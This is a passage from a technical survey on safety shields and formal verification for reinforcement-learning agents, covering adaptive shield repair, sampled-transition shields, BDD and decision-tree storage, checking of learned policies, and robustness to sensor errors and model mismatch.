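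One example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. After a step with high water, the pump must run. After a step with methane, it must be off, because running it could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that pumping for two steps in a row clears the high water, and that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both guarantees.

In the system of Georgescu and colleagues, a monitor pauses the agent when such an event occurs. A program that learns logical rules then weakens the assumptions until they allow the event, and the synthesis tool Spectra checks whether the guarantees can still be met. If they cannot, Spectra produces a strategy with which the environment could force a violation, and the learning program uses this strategy to weaken the guarantees until a shield exists. For the mine, the repaired specification requires pumping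 only when there is no methane. The description of the method does not state whether Spectra used BDDs.

Georgescu and colleagues trained agents for 200,000 steps in a mine where high water and methane never coincided, then tested them in one where they could. The reward penalizes pumping, switching and high water, so values closer to zero are better. The success rate is measured against the repaired guarantees. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are learning algorithms that limit the expected penalty for violations without using a shield.

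| Controller | Reward in the test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | −821 | 0.00 |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | −1,018 | 1.00 |
| DQN without a shield | −672 | 0.00 |
| DQN with the original shield | −747 | 0.00 |
| DQN with the adaptive shield | −765 | 1.00 |
| CPO | −780 | 0.01 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −691 | 0.01 |

The original shield allowed every action when it could find no safe one, and its agent then broke the rules. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian satisfied the rules throughout training but not after the environment changed. The agent with the adaptive shield earned about 93 points less reward than the unshielded agent, but 253 points more than the fixed controller that followed the same repaired rules. It outperformed the controller because the shield let it choose when to pump, for instance while electricity was cheap.

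The specification also included the liveness requirement that high water must always clear eventually. Spectra showed that this could not be guaranteed under the original assumptions, because methane could stay forever and keep the pump off. Georgescu and colleagues therefore added the assumption that the mine is free of methane for two consecutive steps infinitely often. The monitor cannot detect a violation of this assumption, but it can warn after a long wait.

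In general, the shield keeps such a requirement achievable but does not enforce it. From every state the shield allows, some strategy satisfies the requirement in every environment that meets the assumptions, but the learned policy may follow a different strategy. This guarantee is stronger than AG EF, which requires only one favourable run.

For the mine, however, the model's rules ensure that the water clears under every policy. Suppose steps t and t + 1 are free of methane and both have high water. The repaired guarantee makes the pump run at steps t + 1 and t + 2, so by the assumption about pumping, the high water is gone at step t + 3. If the water is not high at one of the first two steps, it has already cleared. The requirement is therefore a universal property of the shielded model under the stated assumptions. The success rates in the table cover only the two safety rules, not this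 requirement.

The second test used *Seaquest*, with PPO and 10 million training steps. In the original model, a submerged submarine loses one unit of oxygen per step, but in the test it lost two once its supply had fallen to 48. Shields built on the original model failed in almost every episode, while the submarine with the adaptive shield never ran out of oxygen. The agent with the adaptive shield earned an average reward of 59, compared with 76 for an agent whose shield used the correct model from the start. With five training runs and standard errors of 20 and 14, this difference may be due to chance. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also avoided running out of oxygen, but their rewards were only about 20.

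The repair weakened the liveness requirements more here. The specification required that the submarine could keep reaching divers at each depth. The faster loss of oxygen made this impossible at two depths, so the repair dropped the requirements for both. Success again meant only that the oxygen lasted, so an agent that never rescued a diver could score 100 per cent.

The faster oxygen loss also began at a favourable time. In the model, the greatest depth is 92 and the submarine rises by 4 per step, so it needs 23 steps to surface from the bottom. At two units of oxygen per step, the ascent uses 46 units, just under the 48 that remained when the faster loss began. The original shield would have let the submarine stay at the bottom until it had 24 units left, and if the faster loss had begun then, no repaired shield could have saved it.

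Repair can also remove requirements that matter. In the mine, the new rules allow high water whenever there is methane, on the assumption that an explosion is the greater danger. The program prints a record of the violated assumption, the state in which it failed and the requirements it removed, so an engineer can decide whether the new specification is acceptable. For one *Seaquest* repair, the record shows an oxygen level of 48 and a depth of 35, followed by the two rescue requirements that were removed.

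### Continuous systems and sampled transitions

Corsi and colleagues' grid includes every possible transition, so building it requires equations of motion simple enough to analyse. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for systems where this analysis is too difficult. The tool divides the continuous states into cells. It finds the transitions by running a simulator from several evenly spaced points in each cell until the next decision and recording the cell where each run ends. It then solves the safety game on the resulting finite model.

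The main example is a bouncing ball that a player must keep in motion by hitting it. The state consists of the ball's height and velocity, and whether it is still moving. Every 0.1 seconds, the player may try to hit the ball, but a hit works only if the ball is at least four metres above the ground. A policy trained only to minimise the number of hits never hit the ball, so the ball came to rest in all 10,000 test runs. Behind the shield, the trained policy used about 35 hits per 120-second run, and the ball kept moving in all 10,000 runs.

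The simulated transitions are only a subset of the real ones, so the model is not conservative. For the ball, the tool combined three heights with three velocities in each cell and simulated each action once from each of these nine starting points. The loss of speed in a bounce is partly random, so these simulations may miss a rare outcome. Brorholt and colleagues' theorem that a shield for the finite model is also a shield for the continuous system applies only if the model includes every real transition.

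The user can introduce other errors. The user has to specify how the tool treats the ball leaving the grid, for example by moving faster than the largest speed in the model. The shield in this experiment treats leaving the grid as safe. The tool also lets the user omit variables, and Brorholt and colleagues warn that a careless omission can make the shield unsound.

They therefore tested the finished shields statistically. With no failure in 10,000 runs, the probability of failure per run is below 0.053 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. The paper's summary of all its models lists the shields as at least 99.47 per cent safe, apparently a misprint for 99.947. For the ball, this result concerns one learned policy, and a different policy behind the same shield could reach a cell where a missing transition matters.

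A CTL check on the same sampled transitions would cover every policy but miss this kind of error, which the simulation could find because it uses the original equations. Corsi and colleagues, by contrast, do not report a separate safety measurement for each shield, since their shields are safe by construction.

### Tables, decision trees and BDDs

Uppaal Coshy first stores a shield as a table with the permitted actions for every cell. Neighbouring cells often permit the same actions, so a second program merges them into larger rectangles. The program extends a rectangle as long as all the cells in it permit the same actions and the rectangle neither overlaps a finished one nor splits an older one into several pieces. The rectangles become the leaves of a decision tree that permits exactly the same actions as the table. The tree compares one variable at a time with a threshold, as in "is the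 velocity below 3?".

| Model | Time to compute the shield | Cells in the table | Time to reduce it | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 218 s | 1,430,000 | 53 s | 2,972 |
| Voltage converter | 1,430 s | 136,800 | 21 s | 571 |
| Random walk | 82 s | 40,000 | 1.5 s | 60 |
| Water tank | 0.1 s | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 |

The voltage converter has only a tenth as many cells as the ball but took more than six times as long. Its behaviour is much more random, so the tool repeated every simulation 20 times. In these experiments, the number of simulations affected the running time at least as much as the number of cells.

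Choosing better variables saved more space than merging cells. When Brorholt and colleagues replaced the ball's height with its mechanical energy, a grid of 1,300 cells was enough, because energy, unlike height, stays constant while the ball is in the air. They computed the shield in 5 seconds and reduced it to 79 rectangles.

None of these papers compares table, tree and BDD versions of the same shield, but the small tank from the earlier section allows a rough comparison. Its table has 32 rows. A decision tree needs only 7 tests if its output outside the winning region does not matter. It first tests the flag and the valve, then compares the level with at most two thresholds. With the variables in the same order, the BDDs for "the shield permits open" and "the shield permits close" have 8 decision nodes each. The tree is smaller because a single test can compare the whole level with a threshold,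 while the BDD tests the level one bit at a time.

For other rules, the BDD is much smaller. Suppose a car may not accelerate if at least three of ten nearby vehicles are too close, and the shield has one bit for each vehicle. A decision tree for this rule needs 164 decision nodes because it keeps every combination of earlier answers on a separate branch. A BDD needs only 24 because it merges all branches with the same number of close vehicles so far, since it no longer matters which vehicles they were.

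The best way to store a shield also depends on how it will be used after synthesis. A compact tree suits a small embedded computer that only looks up permitted actions, and an engineer can read its thresholds. BDDs are more useful when a program still has to combine or check shields, as Corsi and colleagues do at every step. Tempest's table takes the most space per entry because it stores each action's risk instead of just whether the action is allowed, but this lets the user change the risk threshold later.

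### The claim of billions of states

According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current methods can handle environments with billions of states, far more than the 1.43 million cells in the largest model described above. In half of those cells the ball has already stopped, so the tool can mark them unsafe immediately.

The article cites a 2020 paper by Nils Jansen and colleagues on probabilistic shields for the claim, but does not name the model or give a computing time. It also cites the paper for the point that removing features irrelevant to safety can make a model much smaller. The billions may therefore be states of the full environment, while the program that computed the shield worked with far fewer. If states are counted this way, a *Seaquest* shield also handles vastly more than a billion, because the game can show that many different screens, even though the shield's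 model only has to track oxygen, depth and divers.

The guarantee also differs, because a probabilistic shield limits the risk of each action. The claim is therefore not evidence that anyone has proved AG safe for a shield with billions of safety-relevant states.

Of the groups whose experiments this section covers, only Corsi and colleagues say they used BDDs. Judging by the cell sizes they report, their finest grid has between about 35,000 and 60,000 states, depending on whether the border around the visible square is counted. A program could list that many states explicitly. They report computing times but not diagram sizes, so their results do not show how much larger the grid could become before the diagrams no longer fit in memory.

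## Checking the learned policy itself

Under the shield, the close-first policy never fills the small tank to level 6, but the open-first policy may. Engineers cannot determine such differences from the shielded model alone, so to check a particular policy they have to add it to the model.

Let π(s, a) be true when the policy may choose action a in the safety-relevant state s. The transition relation then becomes

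T_π(s, s′) = ∃a. π(s, a) ∧ P(s, a) ∧ T(s, a, s′).

The new conjunct removes every transition that the policy never causes, and the model checker runs the same CTL and LTL algorithms on the remaining transitions. For example, AF(level ≥ 5) means that the level eventually reaches 5 or more. This is false in the shielded model, because the policy may close the valve at the first step and the level may then stay at 3 forever. Adding the open-first policy to the model makes the formula true, and the level reaches 5 or more within two steps.

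If the environment model also has probabilities, adding the policy leaves no free choices, so the model becomes a Markov chain and a probabilistic model checker can compute how well the policy performs. Suppose the tank's level is equally likely to rise by 1 or 2. The open-first policy then needs 1.5 steps on average to bring the level to 5 or more, and its first filling reaches level 6 with probability 1/4.

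The formula for T_π suits a pre-shield, where the policy picks from the permitted actions. With a post-shield, the policy may propose a forbidden action, and π ∧ P then leaves no action. The model then has a dead end that the real system does not, and universal formulas may hold only because the model is missing runs. For a post-shield, the formula should replace π(s, a) ∧ P(s, a) with a relation that is true when the shield outputs a in response to some action the policy may propose in s.

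### Why a neural network is hard to put into the model

With the relation π, we assume that the safety-relevant state determines what the policy may do, but the network usually has other inputs too. A tank policy that reads the exact level might open the valve at 3.2 litres and close it at 3.8, though both levels have the label 3. The drone's policy reads the delivery address, which the shield's model leaves out, so in the same cell it may fly north on one trip and east on another.

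The engineer can still set π(s, a) to true whenever the network chooses a in at least one full state with the label s. The model then includes everything the policy does, so universal properties that hold in the model also hold in the real system, though existential properties may not. If, for every label, the network takes each permitted action in at least one full state with that label, T_π equals T_P and the check proves nothing beyond what checking T_P would.

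Checking π also requires computing its value in every state by querying the network. The shield that tracked ten other vehicles had about a trillion states, so at one millisecond per query this would take about 35 years.

A binarised network, in which weights and neuron outputs take only two values, can be converted to a BDD without querying it in every state. Each neuron outputs 1 when enough of its inputs agree with its weights, so it is a threshold rule, like the one about at least three of ten vehicles being too close. The BDD for a neuron that needs k agreements among n inputs has k(n − k + 1) decision nodes. That is 24 nodes for 3 of 10, as in the vehicle rule, and 2,550 for 50 of 100.

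The diagram can grow much larger in the next layer, where a neuron depends on several of these counts at once. Suppose two hidden neurons read the same 100 inputs, and their weights agree on half of them. After reading 50 inputs, the diagram may have to distinguish 676 pairs of counts, and each further hidden neuron can multiply that number. Real-valued weights make this worse, because nearly every combination of inputs can give a different weighted sum. A particular network's diagram may be smaller than the worst case, but ordinary training does not favour small diagrams.

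Finally, a check of π applies only to the weights that were checked, so it has to be repeated after retraining, unlike the proof of AG safe.

### Querying the network in every reachable state

The network does not have to go into a diagram if the checker can simply ask it what it would do. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, start in the initial state, query the network, and add every action to which it gives a positive probability. They repeat this for each new state until no more appear. The probability of moving from s to s′ in the resulting Markov chain is

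D(s, s′) = Σₐ T(s, a, s′) · π(a | s),

where T now gives probabilities and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses a.

In their small example, the policy goes up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7. Going up leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with 0.8, and going down leads to C with 0.4 and to D with 0.6. The chain therefore moves to B with probability 0.06, to C with 0.52 and to D with 0.42. The model checker Storm then evaluates formulas in PCTL, a version of CTL that replaces the quantifiers A and E with bounds on probabilities.

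Gross and Spieker trained agents with PPO on three small games. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a road; in Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while objects fall; and in Avoidance, an agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles. They checked each policy both as trained and in a greedy version that always takes the most probable action. They also checked the game without any policy, which gives an upper bound for all policies.

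| Probability of | Greedy version | Trained stochastic policy | No policy in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the road (Freeway) | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) | 1.0 (496 states, 0.06 s) |
| Ever colliding (Crazy Climber) | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 0.4 s) |
| Colliding within 100 steps (Avoidance) | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1.0 (15,625 states, 2 s) |

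A shielded model leaves open how well a particular learned policy performs. In the Freeway row, the bound for all policies is 1.0, but the learned policy succeeds 70 per cent of the time.

Crazy Climber is the most interesting case, because the same weights never cause a collision in one version and are certain to cause one in the other. The formula has no time limit, so a small but recurring chance of collision is enough to bring the probability to 1. The result does not show whether the collision comes after ten steps or ten thousand. Many systems sample actions during training and switch to the greedy choice afterwards, so an engineer has to check the version that will run.

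Building the chain took almost all the time, at about 32 milliseconds per state for the stochastic Crazy Climber policy. Gross and Spieker present the restriction to reachable states as a way to save memory. For the stochastic policies in all three games, it reduced the number of transitions by 29 to 42 per cent but did not reduce the number of states.

The agents had no shield, but adding one would be easy, since the program could discard forbidden actions before following them. The larger obstacle is that the model must contain everything the network takes as input. In Freeway and Crazy Climber, each state is a complete, simplified image of the game. A shield's model is small because it omits most of this information, so checking a policy this way usually takes a much larger model than checking its shield. The method also requires discrete states and a policy without memory.

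*Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin et al., 2025) addresses systems with too many states to query. The method builds a graph from recorded runs. Each node is a cluster of similar states, and the transition probabilities come from the recordings. Storm then checks whether, for example, the policy reaches its goal with probability at least 0.95 without first entering an unsafe state.

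The recordings may miss a dangerous transition, so when Le and colleagues find no violation in the graph, they treat the result as inconclusive and simulate runs from states that look risky. They treat a violation in the graph as proof that the policy is unsafe, which seems too strong because a path through clusters can join pieces of different runs that no single run combines, and because the labels "safe" and "unsafe" come from a learned estimate of risk. Their theoretical guarantee also assumes that the graph covers everything the policy can reach, but the recordings may not provide that coverage.

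### Running the game instead of a model

A checker needs no written model if it has a simulator that can save and restore its state. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) used the Atari emulator as the transition relation in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*. They wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games and used the lives count, the reward and the screen image to label each visited state as safe or unsafe. Their program then followed every run of each agent from every random start of the game.

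They tested six agents, trained with methods that were among the best at the time. All six violated 24 of the 42 properties. The only properties that all six satisfied were four that an agent acting at random also satisfies more than half the time. Some agents satisfied "don't die" in games where people find this hard, yet violated properties that need no planning, such as "don't walk out of bounds". The agents are now dated, but the results still illustrate well how little a high average score implies about a safety property.

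This kind of search lists states one by one and uses no BDDs. It avoids the problem of an inaccurate model, at least for a game that will run only in the emulator. It is feasible because the program varies only the start of the game and the agent's choices are fixed, which leaves far fewer runs than a shielded model has.

Giacobbe and colleagues also built a shield from the same program. At each step, it searches a limited number of moves ahead and picks the agent's highest-scoring action among those it finds safe. With this shield, all agents satisfied the properties that require looking only a few moves ahead. The shield cannot detect a danger beyond its limit, just as the shield that looked only one step ahead could not detect the tank's overflow.

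### Making the policy finite

Two 2022 papers from one group at East China Normal University avoid the mismatch between the network's inputs and the finite state by changing the policy. In *Trainify*, Jin, Tian and colleagues do this during training by dividing the continuous states into boxes and giving the network the box instead of the exact state. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, for example, the network receives the same input for any position between −1.0 and −0.8 and any velocity between −0.5 and −0.3. It therefore chooses the same action throughout the box, so π is a relation on finite states.

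The program then builds a finite model from the boxes and checks formulas in ACTL, the universal part of CTL, so that any formula it proves also holds for the real system. If a formula fails, the program splits the boxes where it failed, for example into quarters, and resumes training on the finer division. The loop ends when all formulas hold. If no policy can satisfy a formula, splitting boxes will not help, and the engineer would have to notice this without help from the loop.

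Jin, Tian and colleagues report that policies trained this way earned rewards comparable to those of ordinarily trained policies on six standard control tasks. The method needs equations for the system's motion and assumes that both the policy and the system are deterministic. It also does not apply to a network already trained on exact states.

In *Efficient LTL Model Checking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems using Policy Extraction*, Jin, Wang and Zhang (2022) copy a trained network's policy into a table with one action for each box of states. They sample five states from each box and run the network on each. If at least four of the five actions match, the table stores that action for the whole box. Otherwise, the program samples again. For continuous actions, it stores the average.

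The table does not copy the network exactly. If the network chooses one action in 60 per cent of a box and another action in the rest, repeated sampling still assigns the box the less common action about one time in five. This does not weaken the proof as long as the table, not the network, controls the system. In 500 test episodes per system, the tables and the networks earned similar rewards.

To find the successors of a box, the program computes the region that its states can reach in one step and adds every box that the region touches. It then passes the model and an LTL formula to the tool Spot. For the four systems tested, the results were:

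| System | Property | Boxes | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | The car is fast enough at position 0.2 | 1.2 million | 2,687 s | proved |
| Car on a hill | The car eventually passes position 0.5 | 1.2 million | 2,691 s | proved |
| Pendulum | The angle stays within 90° of upright | 728 | 5 s | proved |
| Pendulum | Whenever the angle is negative, the angular velocity is later positive | 728 | 6 s | not proved |
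| Cart with a rotating arm | All four variables stay between −2 and 2 | 1 million (limit) | 2,731 s | proved for 24 steps only |
| Four cars in a line | No two neighbouring cars collide | 9,721 | 154 s | proved |

The second row is a liveness property of one particular policy. A shield that only prevents unsafe actions would not normally guarantee such a property. The proof covers only starting positions from −0.5 to −0.4999 and starting velocities from 0 to 0.0001. A start outside these ranges would need another search.

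Jin, Wang and Zhang attribute the pendulum's failure to paths that the boxes add to the model. In the model, a run can enter a box at one corner and leave from another, although no real pendulum makes both moves in succession. The policy may well satisfy the property, but the model is too coarse to prove it.

The size of the network had almost no effect on the checking time. For the car, the check took 2,567 seconds with two layers of 16 neurons and 2,574 seconds with two layers of 200. The time depends on the number of boxes, which grows exponentially with the number of variables unless the policy keeps the system in a small part of the state space, as it did for the four cars.

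### Verifying regions of the network's inputs

A neural network verifier checks a network without a model of the environment. Given a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs, it searches for an input that satisfies the first and for which the network's output satisfies the second. If the output condition describes a forbidden action and the verifier proves that no such input exists, the network never chooses that action on inputs that satisfy the input condition. The problem is NP-complete, so even one query can take very long in the worst case.

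*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to decide when the shield can stay off. Where the network provably chooses only permitted actions, the shield would never intervene, so switching it off changes no run and the proof of AG safe still applies.

They trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks and examined the best five on each. In the simpler task, Particle World, none of the five collided in 100 random trials, yet the verifier found inputs for which each of them would choose an unsafe action. The verifier considers inputs in isolation, so these inputs might never occur in a real run. But further tests without a shield recorded collisions in 0.21 to 0.62 per cent of cases. If these are rates per trial, even the worst agent had about a 54 per cent chance of completing 100 trials without a collision.

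The offline work has several steps:

1. A program called ε-ProVe repeatedly divides the input space into boxes and tests sample points, until a box shows no unsafe point or the program gives up on it.
2. Marabou, an exact verifier, checks the boxes that looked safe. If it finds an unsafe input, the box joins the unsafe ones.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe boxes, about 60,000 on average in Particle World, into fewer and larger regions. Some safe inputs end up inside these regions, which costs time but not safety.

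Marabou used a linear-programming solver in these experiments, and it does not use BDDs. Two members of the group, Amir and Katz, had earlier helped build a verifier for binarised networks on top of solvers that combine Boolean logic with arithmetic.

For each Particle World agent, the exact verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours on a cluster, while the other steps took minutes. An episode took 31 to 40 times as long with the shield always on as without one. With the shield on only in the unsafe regions, it was active in 29 to 45 per cent of steps and an episode took 13 to 22 times as long. In the second task, a robot navigating without a map, an episode took 4.4 to 4.8 times as long with the shield always on and 1.5 to 3.6 times as long with it on only in the unsafe regions. The group skipped Marabou in this task to save time, so the safe regions are based on sampling.

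These savings depend on the shield being slow. The shield used by Corsi, Amir and colleagues had to evaluate 1,000 formulas over real numbers at every step. Looking up an action in a finite table or a BDD is so fast that there would be almost nothing to save.

### A small module inside a large robot policy

Exact verifiers cannot handle networks the size of the language and vision models that now control some robots. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) therefore split the policy in two. A large controller maps the camera image and the instruction to a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small safety module with two layers of 32 neurons uses these numbers and simple sensor values, such as distances to obstacles, to choose the action.

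The analysis covers only the small safety module and checks whether it avoids unsafe actions for every possible list of numbers from the controller. The result therefore does not depend on what the controller observes or predicts, and retraining the controller alone does not affect it. A shield's proof similarly does not depend on the policy, but here the safety module is itself a trained network and usually passes the check in only part of its input space.

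| Task | Share of inputs certified | Time | Success without / with shield | Violations without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D playground | 99.4% | 23 s | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Indoor robot, custom controller | 78.9% | 1,522 s | 73.1% / 71.3% | 1.3% / 0% |
| Indoor robot, off-the-shelf controller | 91.2% | 2,691 s | 80.1% / 68.2% | 2.7% / 0% |
| Outdoor robot | 82.7% | 3,271 s | 89.6% / 87.2% | 1.6% / 0% |

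The off-the-shelf controller's success rate fell by 12 percentage points, although the shield changed only 1.13 per cent of its actions. A few replacements at the wrong moments can evidently make a whole trip fail, so the share of replaced actions is a poor guide to how much a shield reduces performance.

The guarantee for the regions that Corsi, Kim and Fox call "provably safe" is statistical. They used ε-ProVe, with settings meant to ensure with 99.99 per cent confidence that at most 0.5 per cent of the certified volume is unsafe. The violation rate can exceed 0.5 per cent because a robot visits some inputs more often than others. Their bound on that rate multiplies the 0.5 per cent by the certified share of the input space and by the policy's highest concentration on any input. If the custom indoor controller visited some inputs 100 times as often as it would under a uniform distribution,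 the bound would be about 39 per cent. The measured violation rates are far lower, but they come from tests, not from the proof.

The group also tested the shield on a physical robot. In 18 episodes with the shield, the robot reached the goal in 11 and never collided. Without the shield, it also reached the goal in 11 episodes but collided in 5. The difference is encouraging, but zero collisions in 18 episodes is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

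### Simulating the agent and the shield together

ProB animates and checks specifications written in B, a formal language for describing systems. Vu (2025), in the thesis *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models*, connects ProB to a trained agent. The thesis includes *Validation of Reinforcement Learning Agents and Safety Shields with ProB*, a 2024 paper that Vu wrote with Dunkelau and Leuschel. In a simulation, the agent's actual network chooses actions while the B model runs alongside it as the shield and determines which actions are safe.

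This puts the agent, the shield and the formal model into one system, but ProB simulates many runs of that system rather than exploring all of them. From these runs it estimates how likely a property is to hold and tests statistical hypotheses about it. An engineer can also replay a single recorded run step by step to find out why something went wrong. Vu applied the method to an agent that drives on a motorway and found that adding Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, an established set of formal rules for automated driving, made the agent safer.

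Gruteser, Rossbach and colleagues (2024) used ProB in a similar way for autonomous trains. They drove the simulation of the formal model with the output of a real perception system and a program that checks that output at runtime. Simulation can expose mistakes in the shield or its inputs that a proof about the finite model assumes don't exist. But it only samples runs, so it can miss rare failures.

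*Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* describes a later shield for motorway driving, developed for a case study at the ABZ conference in 2025 and tested with several trained agents. At each cycle, the program copies the current traffic situation into a formal model and searches ahead only until the next cycle, which keeps the search short. The paper argues that safety until the next cycle is sufficient. The tank example shows that this is not true in general, because the next cycle may begin in a state like (5, open, hold), where it is already too late to prevent a violation. The argument works if the property guarantees that a safe action will still be available, for example by requiring enough distance to brake.

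### What the routes prove and what they cost

| Route | What it establishes | About which policy | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query every reachable state (Gross and Spieker) | Probabilities of temporal properties in the model | The trained network, greedy or stochastic | Up to 22 minutes for at most 40,960 states |
| Train on boxes (Jin, Tian and colleagues) | Universal CTL properties | A network trained to read boxes | Repeated training and checking |
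| Extract a table (Jin, Wang and Zhang) | LTL properties from a given start | The table, not the network | 5 seconds to 46 minutes |
| Verify input regions (Corsi, Amir and colleagues) | No forbidden action in the region | The trained network | 1.4 to 2.3 hours of exact verification per network |
| Simulate with the shield (Vu) | Statistical estimates | The trained network with its shield | More runs for more confidence |

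Querying the network is the most direct way to answer a question about performance if there are few enough full states to list. Extraction is better when the states are continuous and the engineer is willing to install the extracted table. Neither is necessary for AG safe if a checked shield is already in place. For systems with cameras or many sensors, simulation may be the only practical way to learn how often the policy succeeds.

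The routes also differ in what happens when someone retrains the network without repeating the check. After a query-based check or a simulation, the old success rate is out of date, but a shield that stays on still prevents violations. With verified regions, the program still switches the shield off wherever the old network was safe, and the new network may choose a forbidden action there. The same can happen if an attacker replaces the weights. Using verified regions makes the system faster but gives up the main advantage of the shield's proof, its independence from the policy.

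## What happens when the model or the observations are wrong

The proof about the small tank takes the labelling function's output as given. Suppose the tank is really in (3, closed, free), but the sensor reads 2. The shield looks up (2, closed, free) and permits both actions. If the policy opens the valve, the level may rise to 5. The valve then has to stay open for another step, so the level may reach 7 and the tank may overflow, even though the proof is correct and the shield applied its table correctly.

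If sensor readings are sometimes wrong at random, the guarantee is probabilistic rather than absolute. Suppose the sensor reads 2 instead of 3 one time in a hundred, the policy opens the valve whenever it can, and each rise is 1 or 2 with equal probability. Each decision in (3, closed, free) then has a 1 in 400 chance of leading to an overflow. Over a thousand such decisions, the chance of at least one overflow is about 92 per cent.

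### Putting the sensor error into the model

Computing a shield that allows for an error of one unit does not fix the problem if the shield uses only the current reading. At reading 2, with the valve closed and free, the true level may be 1, 2 or 3. Level 1 requires "open", because the tank could otherwise run dry, and level 3 requires "close", so no action is safe for both.

In this tank, storing earlier readings does not help either. Suppose the shield is given the starting state (3, open, free). If the valve closes for two steps and the sensor reads 2 after each, the level may again be 1, 2 or 3. Opening the valve first only postpones the problem. The level is then 4 or 5, so the shield has to close the valve, and unlucky readings on the way down lead to the same three possibilities.

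With one more unit of capacity, the tank has a working shield despite the sensor error. If the tank overflows at 8 instead of 7, opening the valve at level 3 is safe, because the two committed steps raise the level to at most 7. When the valve is closed and free, the shield can open it at readings up to 2 and keep it closed at readings of 3 or more. When the valve is open and free, the shield can keep it open at readings up to 3 and close it at readings of 4 or more.

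The general method is to track the set of states that fit all readings and actions so far, and to solve the safety game on these sets. It also handles partial observation. For example, if a building hides a second drone, the shield has to allow for every cell where that drone could be. The game can become large, since a model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states. For the tank's 32 states that is more than four billion, though most of them never occur.

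### Late and falsified readings

Now suppose the sensor is exact but one step late. If the level falls from 2 to 1 with the valve closed, the shield still receives 2. It permits "close", and the tank may run dry. A shield designed for this delay can avoid the problem without a larger tank. It uses the previous level and the action taken since to narrow the current level to two possible values, and it can always choose an action that is safe for both. When the valve is closed and free, the shield opens it if the late reading is 2 and keeps it closed if the reading is 3 or more.

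An attacker who controls the readings can do more damage than random errors. If the attacker freezes the reading at 2 while the valve is open, the shield permits only "open" at every step until the tank overflows. No policy can prevent this, because the shield overrides any attempt to close the valve. Without the shield, a policy with its own working sensor could have closed the valve in time.

A simple check would catch the frozen reading, because in the model an open valve raises the level by at least 1 per step. A more careful attacker can report only changes that the model allows. Suppose the valve is open at level 3 and the level rises to 5, but the attacker reports 4. The shield permits "open" again, and the level may reach 7. The model allows a rise from 3 to 4, so detecting the attack requires an independent measurement, such as a flow meter in the inlet pipe.

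### Behaviour outside the model

The environment may also do something that the model rules out. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use for synthesis, the shield wins as soon as this happens. Without this rule, synthesis might find no shield, but the rule also means that every later output of the shield counts as correct.

The proof therefore does not cover what an installed shield does next. Suppose a pressure surge raises the level by 3 just after the valve opens in (2, closed, free). The tank is now in (5, open, hold), for which the shield's table has no entry. Depending on the code, the program might crash, return an empty list or permit everything, as the original shield in the mine experiment did. If the same surge starts from (1, closed, free), the tank reaches (4, open, hold), which has an ordinary entry. The shield uses that entry without detecting the surge, and another rise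 of 3 makes the tank overflow.

A deployed system should detect such behaviour. After each step, a monitor can check with one lookup whether T(s, a, s′) is true for the old label, the action and the new label. The automaton that models the environment during synthesis could serve as this monitor. The alarm comes too late if the unexpected event is itself the accident, as when the level jumps from 4 to 7.

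After an alarm, the system needs a fallback with its own safety argument. In state (5, open, hold), closing the valve at once would prevent an overflow but break the hold rule. This is worthwhile if the rule only protects the valve from wear. If closing early could burst a pipe, an emergency drain would be better. Designers cannot use the winning region to choose between these fallbacks, because it contains only states where the shield can still satisfy every requirement.

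### Commands, time steps and code

A permitted action can have effects that the model does not include. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use a train that must stop before a point e. The train is at position x with speed v, it accelerates at rate A or brakes at rate B, and its controller makes a new decision at most T seconds after the last one. The shield permits acceleration only if

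x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

The terms after x are the distance covered during one period of acceleration and the distance needed to brake afterwards.

The shield permits a train travelling at 20 metres per second to accelerate when at least 241 metres remain before its stopping point, assuming that its maximum acceleration A and braking rate B are both 1 metre per second squared and that the time between decisions T is one second. If the brakes achieve only 0.9 metres per second squared, the train can overshoot by 24.5 metres. If the next decision comes after two seconds instead of one, it can overshoot by 43 metres.

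Coarse time steps can also hide a violation between two decisions. A drone that crosses two cells per step could start and end a step in safe cells but fly through a building in between. The finite model has to treat such a step as a crash. Feng and colleagues avoid this by letting the equations of motion run for any length of time up to T, so their proof covers every moment between decisions.

A shield also has no effect on actions that bypass it. If a maintenance worker can open the tank's valve by hand, the model must include this as a possible environment response. There is then no winning region, because the worker could hold the valve open until the tank overflows. The practical remedy is to lock the valve.

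An off-by-one error in the shield's code can have the same effect as a bad sensor. For example, the shield might apply the row for level 2 whenever the level is 3. Generating the code from the proved model can prevent some of these mistakes. Feng and colleagues derive their runtime check from the proved controller this way.

### Transition probabilities learned from samples

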